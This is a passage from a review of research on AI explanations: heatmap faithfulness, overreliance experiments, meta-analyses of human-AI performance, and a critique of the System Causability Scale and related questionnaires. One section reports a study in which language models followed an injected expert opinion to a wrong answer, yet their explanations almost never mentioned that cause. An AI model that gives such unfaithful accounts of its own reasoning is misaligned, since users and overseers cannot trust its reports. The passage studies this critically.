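| Useful explanation | A few reasons in the operator's own terms that can be checked on the spot, with what-if questions on demand | Faithful and detailed results from several methods, traceable to data and model components | Evidence for each claim about the system, with its assumptions and limits, and tests of the explanation method |

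## How a convincing explanation can lead to a wrong decision

### From the explanation to the decision

For a pathologist to decide correctly whether to accept an AI's diagnosis, four things normally have to go right. The heatmap has to show accurately which parts of the slide influenced the AI. The pathologist has to read the heatmap correctly, compare it with the evidence on the slide, and accept or override the diagnosis based on what she finds. Each step has a typical failure, which a convincing explanation tends to make harder to notice.

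An explanation may misrepresent how the model reached its decision. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a credit decision whose explanation cites "employment stability" although the model does not use that variable. Explanations can also be unstable. SHAP, a popular feature-attribution method, usually relies on approximation, so two runs with different random seeds may identify different variables as important for the same applicant.

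Researchers also found that state-of-the-art explanation methods regularly gave conflicting reasons for an algorithm's conclusions, according to *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?* in Communications of the ACM. Most users had no way to settle the conflict and might choose the explanation closest to what they already believed. There is also no agreed score for picking the best method. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of three saliency methods in which users' ratings, users' performance and computed metrics differed on which method was best.

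Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that every post-hoc explanation of a black-box model is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, because if an explanation matched the model completely, the model would no longer be a black box. But this rules out only perfect faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect either, and an approximation can still be good enough for the decision at hand.

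People can also misread a faithful heatmap, because it shows which parts of an image influenced the AI's output but not why. According to the article in Communications of the ACM, doctors who see a heatmap for pneumonia tend to assume that the AI relied on whatever they would have considered most important themselves.

The reader may also never compare the explanation with the evidence. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people seldom analyse explanations one by one. They form a general opinion of the AI's competence, and simply being given an explanation can raise that opinion.

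Finally, she may compare the AI's reasons with her own and draw the wrong conclusion. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) points out that people who notice a conflict between the two often find it easier to explain the conflict away. This leads to over-reliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong. The opposite mistake is to override a correct output because its explanation looks odd.

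A failure at one step does not necessarily make the decision wrong. For example, an unfaithful heatmap does no harm if the pathologist ignores it and examines the whole slide.

### Faithful explanations of wrong outputs

Whether an explanation is faithful and whether the output is right are separate matters, which gives four combinations:

| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
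| Faithful explanation | The pathologist sees the real reason. She accepts the diagnosis if the reason is sound, but may reject it if the program was right by way of a shortcut. | The real reason is on display. She overrides the diagnosis if she can see that the reason is bad, and otherwise accepts the error. |
| Unfaithful explanation | She may sign a correct diagnosis for a reason that played no part in it, and expect too much of the program on the next slide. | A plausible heatmap conceals the error. An odd one may lead her to override the diagnosis, but only by luck. |

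A faithful explanation is most valuable when the program's output is wrong, but even then it is often not enough to reveal the error. If a faithful heatmap highlights the empty margin of the slide, the pathologist can see that the program relied on a scanner artefact. But suppose the program proposed alcoholic steatohepatitis because of swollen liver cells, and the patient has never drunk alcohol. Fatty liver disease linked to obesity and diabetes can look much the same under the microscope. The heatmap faithfully marks the swollen cells, the pathologist finds them a good reason for the diagnosis, and the wrong diagnosis becomes more convincing than it would have been without an explanation. The patient's history would expose the error, but it is not on the slide.

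People can follow wrong advice even when the explanation contains a mistake they could find. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked participants to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Whenever it was wrong, the path it gave as an explanation went through a wall. In the largest mazes, highlighting the path on the maze reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion alone, but writing the path out as a list of moves ("left, up, right") did not. A further version coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed the wall, and over-reliance fell to 0%, although only 15 people saw that version. All of these explanations contained the mistake, but some made it easier to find.

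### An experiment with partly correct heatmaps

Earlier experiments had mostly compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones. Baer and colleagues describe one in which incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. In another, wrong text explanations hurt the joint performance of people and AI at classifying architectural styles, and participants also did worse when they later classified buildings on their own. These experiments measured people's accuracy when working with an AI, so the explanations may have changed their trust rather than their understanding.

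Baer and colleagues therefore varied faithfulness, which they call correctness, in steps and tested whether people could predict what the AI would do. Their 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw curves that a simulated AI had sorted into class A or class B. The researchers made each curve from a 200-point random walk by adding a 30-point peak for class A or a 30-point valley for class B at a random position. The random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the decisive one was hard to find by eye. A heatmap marked its location.

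In the fully correct condition, the heatmap lay over the feature, with some noise to make it look realistic. In the other conditions, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area covered the feature. Each participant saw heatmaps from only one condition. They practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's decision after each one. They then predicted its decision for 20 more without feedback, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy.

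| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Mean accuracy in predicting the AI | Participants who could state the AI's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

People were significantly less accurate with heatmaps that were 70% correct than with those that were 85% or 100% correct. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the data fit both no loss and a loss of almost 15 percentage points. Between 70% and 55%, the researchers could rule out a further loss of ten points or more. They take this as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%. It may also be a floor effect, because heatmaps that were 70% correct were already nearly useless, leaving people close to guessing and with little accuracy left to lose.

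The averages don't show how differently participants performed when the heatmaps were fully correct. Of the 51 participants, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions, while many of the others stayed near chance. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody predicted more than 15 correctly.

More than half of the people who saw a fully correct heatmap still fell below that mark. The heatmap showed them where to look, but they had to work out that a peak meant A and a valley meant B, with no prior knowledge to help them. When asked what the AI had used, six people in this group described only the heatmap and mentioned no feature of the curve. Baer and colleagues concede that their data do not explain the remaining failures.

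Successful prediction did not guarantee understanding either. Of the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct heatmaps, 12 stated the rule, 9 described a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have understood the rule but been unable to put it into words. Others may have learned to use the display without knowing what the AI was doing, which would not count as causal understanding under the 2019 definition.

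Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. When the heatmaps were fully correct, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55% correctness. Their ratings of their understanding were somewhat related to their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct.

The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether the shifted heatmaps misled people or just failed to inform them. The simulated AI was also never wrong, so the experiment did not test the most dangerous column of the earlier table. Baer and colleagues propose varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately.

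### When explanations help

According to Fok and Weld, an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. For example, finding the way out of a maze is slow, but checking a highlighted path is quick. They compare such tasks to NP-complete problems in computer science, where a proposed solution is quick to check although nobody knows a quick way to find one. Highlighting words in a hotel review does not let the reader verify the answer, because it shows which words influenced the program's answer but not whether the review is fake.

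Fok and Weld support this with a list of 29 tasks from published experiments, asking of each whether people with an AI and its explanations outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone. They clearly did in only five tasks, the same five in which the explanations let people verify the AI's answer: solving mazes, two kinds of trivia or factual question, and two sets of multiple-choice questions on which the AI gave interactive rationales. In three other tasks, people with the AI also outperformed both, but when they saw only its answers and confidence scores. The remaining 21 tasks showed no such gain.

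The pattern is striking, but it rests on only five successes, and Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the studies' results were published. Verification can also work in only one direction, since a path through a wall proves that the path is bad but not that the maze has no exit. For most tasks researchers study, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, nobody can verify the answer at the time of the decision. The Ki-67 display described earlier allows verification because the pathologist can look at each nucleus, but a heatmap for steatohepatitis does not.

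Fok and Weld conclude that an explanation's faithfulness is largely irrelevant to performance on such decisions. As with the program that mentions Mallory-Denk bodies, this holds only when users can check for themselves.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the same failures by effort. In their account, people compare the effort of checking an explanation, doing the task themselves, and simply accepting the AI's answer. An explanation should then reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check. In five studies with 731 participants, highlighting paths made no difference to over-reliance in 10-by-10 mazes but reduced it in 50-by-50 mazes. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

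Verifiability alone would not predict these results. A path through a small maze is easy to verify, but anyone can solve a small maze without it. The bonus also changed people's behaviour even though the explanation stayed the same. But Vasconcelos and colleagues also predicted a reduction for 25-by-25 mazes and did not find one, and their theory does not predict how hard a task must be before an explanation helps. Results from paid volunteers solving mazes also may not carry over to a clinic, where the stakes are higher and there is less time.

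An interface could make people examine explanations when they don't do so on their own. Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions. One had people make their own decision before they saw the AI's, another made them wait 30 seconds, and a third showed the AI's suggestion only on request. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

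| Share of participants' choices that named the right ingredient | Without AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs prevented many errors on meals where the AI was wrong, but people using them still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI. Across all meals, people did not do significantly better with the forcing designs than with ordinary explanations, which implies that they lost roughly as much when the AI was right as they gained when it was wrong. People resisted wrong suggestions better with the designs they liked and trusted less. On the complete task, which included choosing a replacement, the forcing designs significantly improved resistance to wrong suggestions only among participants who enjoy demanding thinking.

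This is limited evidence for judging first. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so a 30-second wait may do as much as an independent judgment. Buçinca and colleagues also reported no condition in which the AI gave suggestions without explanations, so their results don't show whether the explanations had any effect. Judging first gives the pathologist a diagnosis to compare with the program's, but when the two conflict, she still needs a way to find out which is right.

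### The average effect on joint performance

Individual experiments on explanations reach conflicting results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. To put different tasks on one scale, it expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

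How well people and AI did together depended largely on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The AI was also right 73% of the time on photographs of birds, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

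The hotel reviews also show why an improvement over people working alone is poor evidence that explanations help. If the AI is better than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their score, even an explanation that only impresses them. A fairer test compares AI with explanations to the same AI without them. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled such comparisons for classification tasks, with 7,706 participants, and found a gain of 0.09 standard deviations. If people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points (an invented figure), that gain would be about one percentage point.

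Even this may overstate the gain, which was 0.05 and not significant in the studies with a low risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals. The format of an explanation therefore seems to matter less than one would expect from the literature on formats.

Almost all of this evidence comes from before generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative systems, and the results follow the same pattern:

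| Synthesis | Comparison | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Haag, 2026 | AI with explanations against AI without | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| *AutoAnalysis*, 2026 | People with AI against people alone | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
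| *AutoAnalysis*, 2026 | People with AI against the better of the two | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

In the newer data, explanations are associated with larger gains over people working alone. This comparison cannot show whether the gains came from people understanding the explanations or deferring to the AI, and *AutoAnalysis* treats the finding as exploratory. Studies that offered explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

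After the 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might put less emphasis on explanations. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this was premature. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. People who received explanations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone when they got no such feedback (g = −0.31), and tended to do better when they got it (g = 0.30), although that interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48).

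This makes sense if people have to learn which explanations to trust. Someone who never finds out whether the AI was right cannot learn how its explanations differ when it is wrong. But the favourable estimate rests on only 24 results, and none of the experiments varied feedback while holding everything else constant, so the finding is correlational, as Berger and colleagues accept. If it holds up, it is a problem for pathologists, who may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or never learn it.

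### When a language model explains itself

A language model can explain its answer in fluent prose, which suits readers far better than a heatmap. But it writes the explanation after the answer, in a separate computation that may not draw on whatever determined the answer. It may instead construct a plausible reason from the question and answer alone.

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. In three of the four models studied, this raised how often the model chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22%. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the models attributed the answer to the expert's opinion in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. A reader would almost always get an explanation that omitted the main cause of the error.

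The explanation may omit the expert because the computation that writes it doesn't use the sentence about the expert, or because it uses the sentence without mentioning it. To find out which, Eftekharizadeh looked for causal access, meaning that the computation that writes the explanation depends on which option the expert had named. He tried three kinds of internal test: finding the components that carry the effect, copying activity from the computation that produces the answer into the one that writes the explanation, and finding and altering a pattern in the model's internal numbers that encodes the named option.

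All three tests produced results that looked like causal access, but in the three main models none passed its control. In the most impressive case, the internal pattern recovered the named option very accurately (R² = 0.95), and altering it clearly changed the model's next-word probabilities during the explanation. Eftekharizadeh then fitted a second pattern the same way but with scrambled labels, so that it carried no information about which option the expert had named. Altering this second pattern reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. A fourth model passed one of the tests, but that test compared alterations of unequal size.

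He concludes that causal access is "not established", so it may still exist. This matters for training models to report their reasons, because a model that uses the information without saying so might learn to mention it. In either case, the explanation misleads the user. The three main models had at most eight billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for the much larger models that most people use.

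Afroogh and colleagues propose that qualified experts verify AI outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, without relying on explanations of the system's internals. This is sensible where such a check is possible. A language model's explanation can help with the check by providing an argument to test. The interactive rationales that Fok and Weld list among the successes seem to have worked this way. In the experiment with the expert's opinion, a user could compare the stated reasons with the question and might find the flaw in them, but she would have to discover for herself that the model had followed the expert.

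## The System Causability Scale and other questionnaires

The simplest way to find out whether an explanation helped someone is to ask them. *Evaluating the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations*, a 2021 survey of evaluation methods by Zhou, Gandomi and colleagues, found that subjective measures such as trust and confidence had become the focus of evaluation with human users. Causability has its own questionnaire, the System Causability Scale (SCS), which Holzinger and colleagues published in 2020 in the same paper as their formal account of explanation. They designed the SCS to measure how useful an explanation seems to its user. Researchers need other evidence to tell whether the user understood correctly or decided well.

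### From usability to causability

The SCS adapts the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke devised in 1986 at the Digital Equipment Corporation. Users of the SUS rate ten statements on a five-point scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The odd-numbered statements are positive about the system and the even-numbered ones are negative. A positive statement scores the rating minus 1, and a negative one scores 5 minus the rating, so each yields 0 to 4 points and more points are always better. Multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100. Holzinger and colleagues point out that people often mistake this score for a percentage, and report that a score above 68 is better than average.

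The SCS also has ten statements and five responses, but it asks about explanations. Three of its statements have close counterparts in the SUS: those on needing support, on inconsistencies, and on how quickly most people would learn. In paraphrase, with the item numbers in brackets, the user agrees or disagrees that:

| Subject | Statements |
| --- | --- |
| Content | the data covered every relevant causal factor that is known, in enough detail (1); the explanations were free of contradictions (7); no further references, such as guidelines, were necessary (9) |
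| Comprehension | the explanations made sense in the user's work (2); the user could follow them unaided (4); most people would soon learn to follow them (8) |
| Causal understanding and prior knowledge | the explanations helped the user to grasp causality (5); the user could combine them with what he or she already knew (6) |
| Delivery | the user could ask for more or less detail (3); the explanations came promptly and efficiently (10) |

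The score is the sum of the ten ratings divided by the highest possible sum:

SCS = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀) / 50

To illustrate the scale, a doctor from the Ottawa Hospital used it to rate the Framingham Risk Tool, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from sex, age, smoking, cholesterol and blood pressure. The ratings, in order, were 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 3, 5, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 43 and give an SCS of 0.86. The three neutral ratings were for the factors in the data, how well the doctor could use the explanations with existing knowledge, and how quickly other people would learn to understand them.

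One doctor's ratings show that a doctor can fill in the form and give different ratings to different statements. They can't show whether a second doctor would agree, or whether the first would give the same ratings a week later. They also can't show that 0.86 is a good score, because the doctor rated only one tool. The Framingham tool is also an easy case because it has few inputs, doctors already know how those inputs relate to heart disease, and there is no neural network to explain. The paper describes no explanation separate from the tool, so the doctor was probably rating the tool itself.

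### What the number means

The lowest possible SCS score is 0.2, because ten ratings of 1 add up to 10. Neutral ratings on all ten items give 0.6. To compare SCS scores with SUS scores, one has to rescale the SCS scores to run from 0 to 100 by multiplying by 125 and subtracting 25.

| Answers | Sum of ratings | SCS | Rescaled to 0–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Strongly disagree" throughout | 10 | 0.20 | 0 |
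| "Neutral" throughout | 30 | 0.60 | 50 |
| The supposed average | 34 | 0.68 | 60 |
| The Framingham example | 43 | 0.86 | 82.5 |
| "Strongly agree" throughout | 50 | 1.00 | 100 |

The supposed average comes from *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), which cites the 2020 paper for the claim that an SCS of 0.68 indicates an average response. But the 2020 paper gives 68 as the average for the SUS and gives no average for the SCS. Because the two scales are scored differently, an SCS of 0.68 corresponds to a SUS score of only 60, and a SUS score of 68 to an SCS of about 0.74. Even 0.74 would not be a proper benchmark, because the two questionnaires contain different questions. A proper benchmark would require collecting SCS scores for many explanations.

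Another problem with the sum, which Holzinger and colleagues themselves raise, is that the ratings are ordinal, meaning that they have an order but not necessarily equal distances between them. The step from "neutral" to "agree" may be smaller than the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", yet the formula counts both as one point. The formula also gives every statement the same weight. A user could strongly disagree that the explanations helped her to understand causality, strongly agree with the other nine statements, and still produce an SCS of 0.92, which is higher than the Framingham tool's score.

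Statements in the SUS alternate between praise and criticism, so someone who ticks "agree" ten times without reading scores a middling 50. In the SCS, agreement always favours the explanation, so the same person gives it 0.80. The drawback of alternating is that people misread negative statements, but the SCS has this problem too. Items 4, 7 and 9 all contain "did not", so a user who noticed contradictions has to disagree that she noticed none. The published table of the Framingham ratings shortens items 4 and 9 to "Need teacher/support" and "Needs references", which reverses their meaning. Read literally, the doctor's 5 for item 4 would mean that he or she badly needed help.

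Item 1 rates the data rather than the explanation. The pathologist with the heatmap of the liver would be right to disagree with it, since a slide doesn't record how much the patient drinks, and a better heatmap couldn't change that. An explanation that listed the program's inputs might receive a lower rating, because the omission would be easier to see. Item 7 has a similar flaw. If a program's reasons vary erratically between similar cases, faithful explanations will seem less consistent than smooth, invented ones.

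No item addresses whether the explanation is true or tests what the user has learned. Only item 5 mentions understanding causality, and it doesn't specify whether this means the causes of the disease or of the program's output. Di Martino and Delmastro add that measuring how causal an explanation is may not help with medical decisions that depend on the effects of different interventions.

### Validation

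Before relying on a questionnaire, psychologists normally test it in several ways. They check whether the items measure one thing or several, whether they give stable results, and whether the scores agree with some independent measure. Searches of preprint and medical databases turn up only one study that set out to validate the SCS. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025) translated the scale into Italian and had a panel of experts judge each item. The translators dropped item 8, on whether most people would learn quickly, because too few of the experts supported it. They kept items 1, 3 and 5 but reworded them to make them simpler and clearer, which left nine items. (Nine ratings can add up to only 45, so anyone who divides the Italian total by 50 will get at most 0.9.)

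In this test of content, experts read the items and say whether they belong. Their objections to item 1 and to item 5, which mentions causality, are useful. But their judgment does not show how actual users' answers to the items correlate, or whether people with high scores understand more.

The SUS is better understood than the SCS. Holzinger and colleagues cite an analysis of two sets of SUS data which found that the scale measures both usability and learnability, although its designers had assumed it measured only one thing. The SCS could likewise contain separate factors for content, comprehension and delivery, which a single total would mix.

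*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) tested a newer scale by having 200 people rate five versions of a fictional classification system that differed in how predictable they were. Some statistics favoured a model in which the items measure a single quality, and others favoured one in which they measure three, but the results were close. A general factor accounted for about 89% of the variance in total scores, which is a good reason to report one total. The researchers then used the scale with a real AI system. The scale measures whether users feel able to predict a system, with items such as "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions", so it overlaps with causability but can't replace the SCS.

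Without an agreed and tested version, researchers have also altered the SCS for their own studies. *Media Forensic Considerations of the Usage of Artificial Intelligence* adds five questions for experts who examine deepfakes. *Measuring the Usability and Quality of Explanations*, which evaluates a web tool for predicting the course of tongue cancer, bases its chart of explainability on only item 2 and item 8, which the Italian panel rejected. Scores from these different versions are not comparable.

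### Doctors' ratings and their decisions

Furby and colleagues collected SCS ratings and decisions from the same people. They used a concept bottleneck model, a network that first scores concepts such as "plaque" or "scale" and then computes its output from these scores. Users can change a concept's score with a slider and see whether the output changes, either to correct a mistake or to ask a what-if question.

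Twelve consultant and trainee doctors with expertise in dermatology each decided whether ten photographs showed malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right on 70% of these photographs, compared with 88% in its general test. Six doctors saw the concept scores and sliders, and the other six also saw saliency maps. The group with the maps got 49 of its 60 decisions right (81.7%), and the group without them got 45 right (75.0%). The two groups' SCS scores were almost identical.

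| Average rating | Concepts and sliders | Concepts, sliders and saliency maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understood the explanations (item 2) | 3.33 | 4.20 |
| Could change the level of detail (item 3) | 3.67 | 2.60 |
| Needed no support (item 4) | 3.33 | 4.00 |
| Explanations helped with causality (item 5) | 3.17 | 2.80 |
| SCS | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The difference of four photographs could easily be chance (p = 0.09 in a one-tailed test), so there may have been no improvement in the doctors' decisions for the SCS to miss. The study also had no group of doctors without the AI, so it cannot show whether either kind of explanation helped. The average ratings fit six respondents in one group and five in the other, so one doctor seems not to have completed the questionnaire.

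The individual ratings are more informative than the total, in which opposite differences between the groups cancel out. Doctors with saliency maps reported understanding the explanations better but having less control over the detail, even though both groups had the same sliders. They may have reported less control because they hardly used the sliders, making only 11 of the 93 adjustments.

The SCS also did not capture a pattern in how the doctors used the sliders. When they left the sliders alone, they agreed with the model on 82% of the photographs, more often than the model was right. Furby and colleagues interpret this as over-trust, but the doctors may have used the sliders mainly when the output looked wrong, which would make agreement higher on the remaining photographs anyway. Either way, doctors who used the sliders and doctors who never did gave nearly the same SCS scores, 0.68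 and 0.67.

### Ratings from people who saw no explanation

The same paper reports a larger study, in which 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played the card game Blackjack with advice from a model. Some had an accurate model, which chose the best move in 99% of test cases, and others an inaccurate one, which did so in 81%. Within each half, one group received only the suggested move and three groups received different kinds of explanation. A move counted as correct if it matched a standard strategy guide. These are the results for the four groups without sliders:

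| Model and explanation | Correct moves | SCS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate model, no explanation | 84.6% | 0.74 |
| Accurate model, concept scores | 91.0% | 0.78 |
| Inaccurate model, no explanation | 78.1% | 0.71 |
| Inaccurate model, concept scores | 81.4% | 0.74 |

Ratings and performance rise together here, which is the paper's best evidence that the SCS measures something useful. But the people who received no explanation also filled in the questionnaire, and their scores were well above neutral. On average, they agreed that they had understood the explanations and received them promptly. Presumably they were rating the suggested moves, or the program in general. With the accurate model, adding concept scores raised the SCS score by only 0.04, or two rating points out of a possible 50.

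Furby and colleagues suggest that the scores were similar because each participant saw only one version and had nothing to compare it with. This is plausible, and it makes a single SCS score hard to interpret. Doctors rated explanations of skin lesions at 0.67 to 0.68, while Blackjack players gave scores of 0.71 to 0.74 when they had no explanation. The doctors' scores may be lower because experts are harder to please, or because diagnosing melanoma demands more of an explanation than a card game does, so the gap does not show that the explanations they saw were worse than none. A study that reports an SCS score therefore needs a comparison group that does the same task without explanations.

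### Ratings of explanations that people hardly read

Experts can also rate explanations they have barely used. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) had seven health professionals assign simulated patients in a pandemic to intensive care, a hospital ward or home treatment. In one round a software agent gave advice, in another it divided the patients between itself and the human, and in a third it decided alone while the human watched. After each round the experts completed the SCS, with only a small change to item 10. The researchers used the answers to decide what to ask in the interviews that followed, rather than as measurements.

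In the round with advice, the experts rated the usefulness of the explanations at 3.38 out of 5 on a separate questionnaire, and afterwards all of them described explanations as useful. But in interviews they said they had been under too much time pressure to read many explanations, which the ratings alone would not have shown. One remarked that "all that text took too much time to read". Another had ignored the explanations because he took the agent to represent the views of other doctors.

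Some of these ratings were probably about explanations in principle. A doctor can believe that an agent should explain itself and still decide without reading its explanations. In the round in which the agent decided alone, five experts said they had read explanations, and they gave item 5 an average of 3.67. That rating means more than one from someone who skipped the text, but the questionnaire doesn't distinguish between them. To do so, researchers would have to record which explanations people opened and for how long.

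### Other rating scales

Fahland and colleagues describe a scheme by Hoffman and colleagues that separates the goodness of an explanation from the user's satisfaction with it. Goodness is assessed with a checklist of yes-or-no questions, including whether the explanation is correct, comprehensive and coherent. Satisfaction is the extent to which users feel they understand the system well enough. Separating the two avoids one weakness of the SCS, which adds a judgment of the data to a report of the user's own experience. Hoffman and colleagues also call for methods to elicit and analyse users' mental models, meaning their understanding of the system and its context.

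Fahland and colleagues developed a scale for explanations written by language models. They wrote 40 statements about eight qualities, such as completeness, clarity and trust. In three rounds, panels of five judges sorted the statements into categories without knowing which category each was meant for, and the researchers reworded those that the judges misplaced. They kept the best three statements for each quality, 24 in all. The judges put statements about trust and curiosity in the intended category 96% of the time, but those about comprehensibility only 47% of the time, often confusing them with clarity. If judges sorting statements at leisure can't tell the two apart, ordinary users probably don't either.

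The researchers then gave the scale to users, 47 of whom provided usable answers. The items for most qualities were reasonably consistent with one another, except those for compactness. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a set of items go together, was 0.49 for compactness, while 0.6 to 0.8 is conventionally acceptable. This is more testing than the SCS appears to have had, though 47 people is a small number for a scale with so many parts.

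The users also saw a reference explanation by the researchers, who told them to treat it as the truth. This let them judge completeness and soundness against a standard, which the SCS does not provide. It is practical only in a study, because in real use nobody has a correct explanation to compare with. Even with the reference, users who trusted the language model more rated its explanations higher. In the example about loan approvals, trust accounted for about half of the variation in ratings of fidelity that the other factors left unexplained. It's not clear whether good explanations increased users' trust or trust led users to rate the explanations higher. The trust items also covered confidence in the model's explanations, so the two measures partly overlapped.

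### Whether ratings predict performance

These difficulties would matter little in practice if people who liked an explanation also did better with it. Two studies by the same researchers provide conflicting evidence on whether they do.

In the first, *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2021) showed people a bank's automated refusal of a loan. One group of 48 received a fixed explanation of which factors had counted against the applicant, and could search the web for anything else. A second group of 49 could click on terms in the explanation to open overviews that answered questions such as why, how and what for. Both groups answered seven questions, such as which kinds of credit inquiry affect the applicant's score, and then rated their satisfaction on an adapted SUS. The group with the overviews answered significantly more questions correctly (p = 0.036). It seemed less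 satisfied, although that difference could be chance (p = 0.245). One item did show a clear difference, with people rating the interactive version more cumbersome (p = 0.004).

Sovrano and Vitali think that paid participants enjoy a tool less when it gives them more to read, because learning takes effort and they want to finish quickly. This effort lowers the tool's score on a usability questionnaire, even when the effort produces the better answers.

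Sovrano and Vitali changed these conditions for their second study, *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021). They recruited 68 unpaid students and told them after each answer whether it was right. The first version of the explanations was a document of more than 50 pages. The second let students open overviews on how and why, and the third added more kinds of overview and a box for typing questions. For the loan system, quiz scores and satisfaction both tended to rise from the first version to the third. For a second system, which predicted heart disease, the third version again produced better quiz scores than the first, but satisfaction did not differ reliably between the two.

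The agreement is therefore weaker than it looks. After Sovrano and Vitali corrected for making several comparisons on each measure, the only main result that remained significant was that students did better on the loan quiz with the third version than with the document. No difference in satisfaction remained significant. Both studies also compared groups, so they don't show whether the most satisfied individuals scored best. Both used the SUS, so their results apply to the SCS only by analogy.

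Two experiments described earlier add to the doubt. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, choosing the design with the best ratings would have let more of the AI's errors through. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings of their own understanding stopped tracking their accuracy once the heatmaps were faulty, which is when a warning would be most useful.

Ratings and performance can thus agree, as in the Blackjack groups, but nobody can tell in advance when they will.

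### The case for keeping questionnaires

Satisfaction is part of the definition of causability, and only the user can report it. It also matters in practice, because a pathologist who finds an interface tiresome may stop opening the explanations, however accurate they are. A ten-item questionnaire takes an expert a few minutes to complete, whereas measuring whether users decide correctly requires many cases with known answers, which are not available for some tasks.

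SCS scores are more useful when the same people rate several explanations. In *APOLLO* (2024), a study of a language-model tool that warns users about phishing emails, every participant completed the SCS for each of four kinds of warning. A person who tends to agree with everything will do so for all four, so the differences between the warnings are easier to interpret than any single score.

Separate ratings can also show developers what to improve first. In *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, three physicians rated an AI's explanations of 50 clinical cases on seven dimensions. The average ratings fell below the midpoint of 3 on every dimension except conciseness, which averaged 3.13. Overall clinical usefulness averaged 2.07, and counterfactual reasoning was lowest at 1.77. From a single total, the developers would have learned only that the physicians were dissatisfied. The separate ratings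 suggest that shortening the explanations further would achieve little, and that the physicians wanted to know what would have changed the AI's output.

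## Measuring whether decisions improve

To establish whether an explanation makes experts decide better, researchers must run an experiment where they give experts real cases to decide and check the decisions against the right answers. A questionnaire such as the SCS cannot establish this.

### The arms of the experiment

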